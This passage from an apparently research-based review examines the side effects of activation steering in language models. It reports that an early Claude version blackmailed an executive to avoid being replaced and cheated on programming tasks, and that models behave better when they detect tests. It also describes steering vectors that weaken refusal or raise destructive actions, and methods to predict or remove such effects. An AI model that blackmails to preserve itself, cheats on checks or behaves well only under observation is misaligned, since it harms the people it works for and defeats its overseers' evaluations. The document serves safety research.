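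Of the 990 changes Siu and colleagues measured, 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial. The harmful changes were also larger, accounting for 84 per cent of the entanglement when changes were squared. The exception was epistemic integrity, which improved more than it worsened when they suppressed refusal.

Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers by as much as 28 per cent to the left and Llama's by as much as 25 per cent to the right. If hallucination and politics were connected in the world, we would expect both models to move the same way, so accidental overlap is more likely. The same reasoning applies to differences between steering methods. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against inventing facts, PCA also reduced its misreporting of supplied texts, but CAA increased it. They suggest superposition as the cause but call this a hypothesis, because they did not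 trace any side effect to particular directions.

The link between refusal and social behaviours looks less accidental. Suppressing refusal consistently made social behaviours worse, including sycophancy, and they were the most sensitive group in all three sizes of Qwen that Siu and colleagues tested. This may be because the two concepts are related, since declining fewer harmful requests and contradicting the user less are both ways of being more accommodating, but that is speculation. Other effects of suppressing refusal varied between models. Toxicity and moral judgment deteriorated severely in Llama but barely changed in Qwen.

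No method was best for everything. When the methods targeted hallucination, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement exceeded 1 in only 2 of the 15 combinations of method and model. Effectiveness divides the gain by the remaining gap, which can only make the gain look larger, so the gain in the other 13 combinations was generally smaller than the typical side effect. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse.

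Dropping the filter on next-token probabilities often more than doubled the entanglement. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target examples brought it back down for refusal and hallucination. The restriction worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias look much like ordinary instructions and the steering therefore turned on too often. Even with it, steering Llama against misreporting texts made the model more biased and worse at moral judgments, and led it to answer some harmful requests.

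### How far to trust these numbers

All the models in *SteeringSafety* are small, and the tests are in English. Siu and colleagues limited free-form answers to 64 tokens and did not let the models reason before answering. They used GPT-4o to judge social behaviours. Its ratings match human ratings only moderately well, and they advise treating those results as trends.

Sampling noise adds to the problem, because each social behaviour has only about 110 prompts. If steering changed a tenth of the answers at random, with each change equally likely to be better or worse, a behaviour's score would typically move by √(0.1/110), or 3 percentage points. The entanglement formula squares every change, so noise in different datasets can't cancel out. The 12.9 points for suppressing refusal are far above this level, but the 3.7 points for bias steering may be mostly noise. Siu and colleagues test individual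 changes for statistical significance, but none of their five methods uses a random vector, so the benchmark doesn't show how much entanglement steering in a random direction would cause.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could produce the same effect. They ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 6,000 programming requests, took the difference between their average activations, and added it to the original model at several layers.

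They then gave the models two sets of harmful requests, covering 16 categories such as disinformation and economic harm, and counted the answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent. The percentages on one set were as follows:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
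| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports also increased harmful answers. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not produce a comparable increase, so the effect depends on what the model learned to do with the code, not just on being fine-tuned on code.

The rate of harmful, coherent answers depended heavily on the strength of the steering. In Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 0.3 per cent at a multiplier of 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to 12.8 per cent at 3 and zero at 5. At 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent, so the zero reflects general damage, which someone who counted only harmful answers could mistake for safety. The rate was 23.3 per cent in the main comparison, which also used a multiplier of 3, so the exact rates seem to depend on details of the set-up.

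Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than the fine-tuning it was derived from. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their main comparison steers with three times the average shift that fine-tuning produced at each steered layer. At a multiplier of 1, which adds that shift once, the steered model was almost as safe as the original.

Cao and colleagues measured only responses to harmful requests, which also limits the conclusion. A vector that merely weakened refusal could raise the rate in all 16 categories without changing anything else about the model's character. They note that the emergent misalignment Betley and colleagues described differs from an ordinary failure of refusal, because a model can refuse direct harmful requests and still behave badly in open conversation. A 2025 study by Dunefsky and Cohan, which Cao and colleagues cite, gives better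 evidence for a broad change. Steering a model towards vulnerable code produced harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts.

Refusal seems easy to disturb. Cao and colleagues cite one study in which random vectors weakened it, and another in which vectors for answering in a structured data format made attacks on a model's safeguards more successful, though output format has no obvious connection to harm. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) likewise measured how vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, which were not built to affect refusal, changed the success rate of such attacks. Anyone who finds that a vector increases harmful answers therefore has to rule out that almost any vector would do the same.

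### Do character traits move together?

Some character traits tend to occur together in people, and a model might represent them with overlapping directions. Researchers can test this with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced an automated method for building them. It prompts a model to answer the same questions with and without a trait, has another model score the answers, and builds a difference-in-means vector from them.

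A small experiment in a reply to *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* measured several traits at once, with a random vector for comparison. The original vector concerned automated grading. The author of the reply also steered with separate vectors for the evaluator and for the grading criterion, all at the same strength:

| Vector | Agreeableness | Openness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Power-seeking |
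|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 84 | 34 | 21 | 5 | 19 |
| Original | 62 | 68 | 34 | 30 | 5 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 77 | 44 | 37 | 15 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 80 | 27 | 21 | 2 | 13 |
| Random | 78 | 87 | 31 | 23 | 2 | 24 |

Steering can lower agreeableness without raising all four of the darker traits. The evaluator vector did both, which is consistent with a single direction running from a pleasant character to a ruthless one. But the criterion vector lowered agreeableness almost as much while slightly reducing Machiavellianism and power-seeking, and the original vector lowered it most while leaving psychopathy unchanged. The random vector changed no trait by more than 5 points, which suggests that the larger shifts weren't just general damage to the model. However, one random vector is a small sample, and the author describes the work as rushed.

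Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, applied the persona-vector method to a larger set of traits. They created deliberately harmful assistants to test protective instructions for conversations with people in distress. They built vectors for eight unhealthy ways of responding, such as superficial engagement, and dropped one or two that had little effect, depending on the model. Steering with a single vector at a multiplier of 2 already made some answers incoherent. To limit this problem when combining vectors, they kept only the part of each vector that lay within the main directions of the model's normal activations. The resulting assistants gave more harmful answers in every category tested. However, the main results measure the joint effect of all the vectors, so they don't show whether strengthening one trait also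 strengthens the others.

### Emotion vectors in frontier models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models, but Anthropic has also steered its own models. In the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, Sofroniew and colleagues used a scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios. Adding the vector for "desperate" raised the rate, and adding the one for "calm" lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated in programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet honestly.

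The two vectors had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, although Anthropic's summary of the experiments gives no comparison with random vectors. The effects also fit human psychology, since desperate people are more likely to cheat. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar result in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where steering along a direction from calm to desperate made blackmail more or less frequent. The direction that separated the model's decisions to blackmail from its decisions not to was much harder to steer with. Because the link appears in models from two companies, it is more likely to reflect related concepts than a geometric coincidence.

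Other effects were less predictable. Moderate steering towards anger made Sonnet 4.5 blackmail more often, but strong steering made it reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector, which an engineer might try in order to make an assistant more confident, also increased blackmail.

According to *The Geometry of Yes*, suppressing positive emotions similarly makes a model less sycophantic but harsher. The essay also cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which models trained to be warm became more sycophantic and less accurate. Because this happened without a steering vector, the link between warmth and sycophancy probably comes from the concepts rather than from steering.

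Even steering toward "calm" may not be safe. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes experiments on reckless actions during tasks the model carried out on its own. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of that report, vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and perfectionism made them less common. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't prove that one vector would have both effects. But an engineer who had checked only for blackmail could have chosen a calming vector and made the assistant more careless with other people's files.

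### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Laboratories also use steering to check their safety tests. Models can often detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. If researchers suppress this awareness by steering and the model starts to misbehave, its good behaviour may have depended on detecting the test.

Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, misaligned responses sometimes increased. Anthropic also examined suppression in Claude Opus 4.6, in a February 2026 system card. According to savvyoverthinking in *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, the largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same set of notes as *Section 4b*, reports nearly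 the same result for Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

This pattern may arise because the models refuse misuse more strictly when they recognize a test. But the behaviours that changed most are also the ones that random and unrelated vectors can disturb, so the steering may instead have weakened refusal directly. Deciding between these explanations requires comparisons with unrelated vectors.

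The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using the blackmail scenario. gentic.news reports that control vectors with unrelated meanings, such as one about where things go on a shelf, may have changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did. If so, a higher blackmail rate after steering isn't enough to show that the model had behaved well only because it recognized a test, and an unrelated vector is a poor substitute for an unsteered baseline. Researchers need both the unsteered model and many control vectors to see how much the results vary when the vector's meaning is irrelevant.

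*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness in open reasoning models significantly affected safety, but the effects differed from model to model.

Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in normal use. A steering vector made it act during an evaluation as it would in normal use. This shows that the method can work when the difference in behaviour is simple and deliberately trained, but not that blackmail under steering reveals what an ordinary model would do outside a test.

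Side effects are harder to catch when users don't know the model is being steered. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would use hidden safeguards, including steering vectors, to make the model less helpful on certain requests about developing frontier AI. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. Users might not have been able to detect such steering from the answers. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation, the model cheated more on programming tasks, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

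## Can side effects be predicted and removed in advance?

Testing a steered model on every behaviour that matters is slow, and a side effect may appear only in a scenario nobody tested. Engineers would rather inspect the steering vector before using it. If side effects come from overlapping directions, an engineer should be able to predict them from the angles between the vector and other concept directions, and remove them by subtracting the overlap.

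### Forecasting compliance from one angle

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tried to predict and remove the side effects of steering on refusal. They built CAA vectors for nine traits, including self-awareness, sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They steered each model with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and counted how often it complied with harmful requests, both when the requests were plainly worded and in two conditions that made refusal less likely.

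On plain requests, compliance usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. Across all conditions, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them less compliant.

The researchers then computed each model's refusal direction, r, as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. For every steering vector they measured how much compliance changed per unit of α, and fitted a straight line:

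change in compliance per unit of α = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r)

The table gives the share of the variation between vectors that the line explains:

| Model | Plain requests | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

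In condition A, the cosine explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in five models but only 2 per cent in the smallest. Steering changed the smallest model's compliance by only 1.4 points on average there, which left hardly any variation to explain, so the low figure probably has little to do with the model's size.

The fitted lines were steep in the larger models. For Qwen 32B in condition A, a difference of 0.1 between two vectors' cosines with refusal predicts a difference of about 19 points in their effects on compliance per unit of α. For Llama 2 7B, the predicted difference is about 4 points. Overlap with refusal also matched the vectors' effects on the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced these refusals, and a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased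 them.

This is evidence that side effects can be predictable, because an engineer can compute the cosine without running the steered model. But each line is fitted to only nine vectors, which form two clusters, one pointing towards refusal and one away from it. A line through two clusters can fit well even if the cosine doesn't help rank the vectors within a cluster. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also didn't test the lines on new vectors. And the method covers only one known side effect at a time. A vector perpendicular to the refusal direction might still make the model less honest, and the engineer would need an honesty direction and another set of measurements to find out.

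### A wider test

Ong and colleagues measured side effects on 67 behaviours and got a much less encouraging result. The cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures of similarity explained 23 per cent. Vectors that pointed more towards the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusal, so a low cosine with refusal did not indicate that a vector was safe.

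One reason is that side effects aren't always symmetric. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so its sign can't correctly predict both effects.

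Even in a linear network, steering towards one concept can change the reading of another when the cosine between their steering vectors is zero, because a concept's steering vector and its probe can differ. Suppose two concepts have the steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probes (1, −0.3) and (0.3, 1). Adding the first steering vector raises the reading of the second concept by 0.3, and adding the second lowers the reading of the first by 0.3.

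The two studies more likely disagree about refusal because of their prompts than because of their models. Both included Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Ong and colleagues averaged over six kinds of prompts, and most of these, such as coding questions, give a model little reason to refuse. Li, Fastowski and colleagues counted compliance only on harmful requests. The cosine may be a useful check for a handful of attitude vectors on harmful requests but a poor one in general.

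Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered text. They trained a linear probe pⱼ for each behaviour j, and a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steered layer from the activations at that layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W vᵢ) · pⱼ

The matrix estimates what the steering vector will become by the later layer. This method needed at most about 2,000 generated texts per model, whereas measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time.

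Its rankings of side effects were much rougher. They correlated with the measured rankings at 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. An engineer could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that the spacing of sparse-autoencoder directions helps predict how easily each one steers refusal, but leaves side effects to future work.

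### Subtracting a protected direction

The simplest repair is to remove from the steering vector whatever lies along a direction the engineer wants to protect. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r

This resembles directional ablation, but it changes the steering vector and leaves the model's own activations alone. In the three-dimensional example from the start, the sycophancy vector was v = (2, 1, 2), and it disturbed a politeness probe along (0, 1, 1). The repair has these steps:

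1. Scale (0, 1, 1) to length 1, which gives r = (0, 0.71, 0.71).
2. Take the dot product v·r, which is 2.12.
3. Multiply r by 2.12 to get the overlapping part, (0, 1.5, 1.5).
4. Subtract it from v, which leaves v' = (2, −0.5, 0.5).

The dot product of v' with (0, 1, 1) is zero, so steering with v' doesn't change politeness. The table shows what else happens to the activation (1, 3, 2). The last column is the probe along (1, 0, −1), which the original vector left alone:

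| Added vector | New activation | Sycophancy score | Politeness | Other concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3, 2) | −4.5 | 5 | −1 |
| v | (3, 4, 4) | 4.5 | 8 | −1 |
| v' | (3, 2.5, 2.5) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2v' | (5, 2, 3) | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

The repair protects politeness but halves the effect on sycophancy. Doubling the repaired vector restores that effect but also raises the reading of the other concept by 3, a new side effect that an engineer who checked only politeness would miss.

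If the cosine between v and r is c, the repair keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the effect on the target's own probe. The loss is 1 per cent at a cosine of 0.1, 9 per cent at 0.3, and 81 per cent at 0.9. So the repair weakens the effect only slightly when two unrelated concepts overlap a little by accident. When the concepts are related, it may remove much of what made the vector work.

Giving in to a baseless objection and changing one's mind because of good evidence both involve moving towards the user's view, but suppressing sycophancy should stop only the first. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a separate direction for each behavior and tests subtracting the overlap, but only in a preliminary experiment on one multiple-choice benchmark.

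When Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from their vectors, the average change in compliance shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models and by 11 per cent in the smallest. In Qwen 14B under condition A, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The cosine explained 91 per cent of the variation in that case, but a good predictor need not be the main cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that vectors pointing away from the refusal direction may also disturb other parts of the refusal mechanism, which subtracting one direction does not correct. They add that later layers may recreate the removed component.

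### Learning what to subtract

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026), by two of the same researchers, introduced constrained ablation for safe steering (CAST), which learns the direction to remove from each steering vector instead of assuming it is already known. CAST subtracts the vector's component along the learned direction and stretches the result back to the vector's original length. Training searches for the direction that best preserves refusal of harmful requests, within limits on how far the intended effect may change and on new refusals of harmless requests.

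They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, chosen because they steer reliably. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with at α = 1, averaged over the three behaviours and seven test conditions:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
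| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction subtracted | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88 per cent of the intended effect on average in Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. They raised refusals of harmless requests by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. The improvement also held in three test conditions that Li and Kasneci had left out of training. Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for the corrigibility vector in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

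Li and Kasneci's results show that a steering vector with the intended effect and little or no safety cost exists, which is enough for engineering purposes. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that the safety cost comes from a separable part of the original vector. Subtracting one component and restoring the length can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away from it, so the corrected vector may be quite different from v. In the Qwen models, compliance even fell below the unsteered rate. Removing a harmful part would only have brought it back to that rate, so the correction must also have strengthened refusal.

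The same geometry makes their comparison of ranks hard to interpret. The rank is the number of directions removed, which was one in the main experiments. For power-seeking in Qwen 7B, removing two directions reduced compliance a little further but more than halved the intended effect, and removing four or eight was no better than removing one. But subtracting several components from a single vector is the same as subtracting their sum, so removing one well-chosen direction can always give the same result as removing eight. The differences must come from training, so they aren't evidence of how many dimensions refusal has.

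The averages also hide some remaining harm. Averaged over the three behaviours, the corrected vectors never raised compliance by more than 5 points. For corrigibility alone, they raised it by 12.5 points in one condition in Llama at α = 1.5, though the original vector had raised it by 47.2. Training had used multipliers of only ±0.5 for this model.

A correction for one vector doesn't fully work for another. The directions learned for different behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci subtracted the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector in Qwen 7B, the vector raised compliance by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. With a direction trained for that vector, compliance fell by 5.5 points. The original vector changed sycophancy by only 0.05 on a 10-point scale, so a vector can have a large side effect even when it has almost no intended effect.

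The Llama results also show a limit of predicting side effects from angles. Reversing a steering vector flips the sign of its cosine with the refusal direction, so adding and subtracting the vector should have opposite effects on refusal. In several conditions, both made Llama more compliant.

### Applying the vector only where it is needed

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different method, conditional activation steering (also abbreviated CAST), which leaves the steering vector unchanged but restricts when it is applied. The goal was to add a refusal vector without making a model refuse everything. A second vector, c, separates one class of prompts, such as harmful requests, from the rest. The method compares the cosine between h and its projection onto c with a threshold, then either adds the steering vector in full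 or doesn't add it at all. A search over training prompts selects the threshold, the layer, and whether values above or below the threshold count as a match.

In the model Hermes 2 Pro, conditional steering raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent, and for harmless requests only from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. Conditions can also be joined with "or", for example to refuse requests that involve either hate speech or legal advice. But Lee and colleagues found that adding refusal with some rules often worked less well when other rules in the same model removed it, and they suggest that the rules conflicted.

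Conditional steering makes side effects rarer but not milder. If a vector harms 10 per cent of the answers it steers and the condition applies to 2 per cent of prompts, it harms only 0.2 per cent of all answers, but still 10 per cent of those the engineer wanted to steer. The condition also works only if the model represents the relevant classes of prompts differently. Lee and colleagues could confine a model to one subject more effectively when that subject was distinct from the others, and Siu and colleagues' restriction worked badly for questions about bias. *GAPS* (2026) points out that later conditional methods still add the whole vector whenever they steer, and proposes choosing whether to steer each neuron separately at each step.

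### Perpendicular does not mean independent

Every repair by subtraction makes one vector perpendicular to another at the layer where steering happens. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this also stops the two directions from affecting each other in later layers. They trained a direction that controls refusal but is perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one made the activations in later layers align less with the other. A later layer can read from one direction and write to another, whatever the angle between them.

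Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer examined. By adding this requirement to the training, they found several directions that still influenced refusal and hardly affected one another. Independence is therefore achievable, but refusal has several independent parts, and an engineer who protects only one leaves the others unprotected. They checked independence only under ablation and at the last token of harmful instructions, so it might not hold when vectors are added or for other prompts.

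Protecting several directions requires removing them from the steering vector together. In the worked example, removing politeness and then the other concept would bring back some of the overlap with politeness, because the two directions aren't perpendicular. The projection that Wang and colleagues use to delete a set of directions from an activation avoids this. Applied to v, it leaves (1, −1, 1), which affects neither concept but keeps only a third of the effect on sycophancy. Because the example has only three dimensions, protecting a third direction outside the plane of the first two would leave nothing. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so protecting a hundred directions unrelated to the intended effect removes little of it, but protecting a few closely related ones can remove much of it.

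An engineer also has to know which directions to protect. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The model showed neither behaviour afterwards. But when system prompts told it to explain science in Ducky's style, it discouraged friendships in 45 per cent of its answers to test questions, while a model that hadn't read the documents never did. Steering could also bring out such linked behaviours, even after Hahm and colleagues had projected the unwanted behaviour's direction out of the steering vector. An engineer who hadn't seen the documents would be unlikely to predict that changing how the model explains science could also change what it says about friendships.

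*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) avoids listing concepts by treating them as a population. Among the new activations x that have the desired alignment with the target and a fixed length, it chooses the one that minimizes

E[(f · (x − h))²]

where f is a randomly chosen non-target direction and E denotes the average over all of them. This limits the average side effect, so a large change in one rare but important concept can still get through. Any list or population of directions also has to remain valid in use, and a direction computed from short prompts may track something else late in a conversation.

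The number of checks grows quickly as well. With 67 behaviours there are 4,422 effects of one behaviour on another, 2,211 pairs of vectors that an engineer might add together, and 47,905 sets of three. Testing the pairs doesn't settle the larger sets. Suppose three perpendicular steering vectors each add 1 to a different coordinate, all starting at zero, and a neuron in a later layer computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

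and weakens refusal by that amount. Any one of the vectors leaves the neuron at zero, and so does any two. All three together raise it to 0.5.
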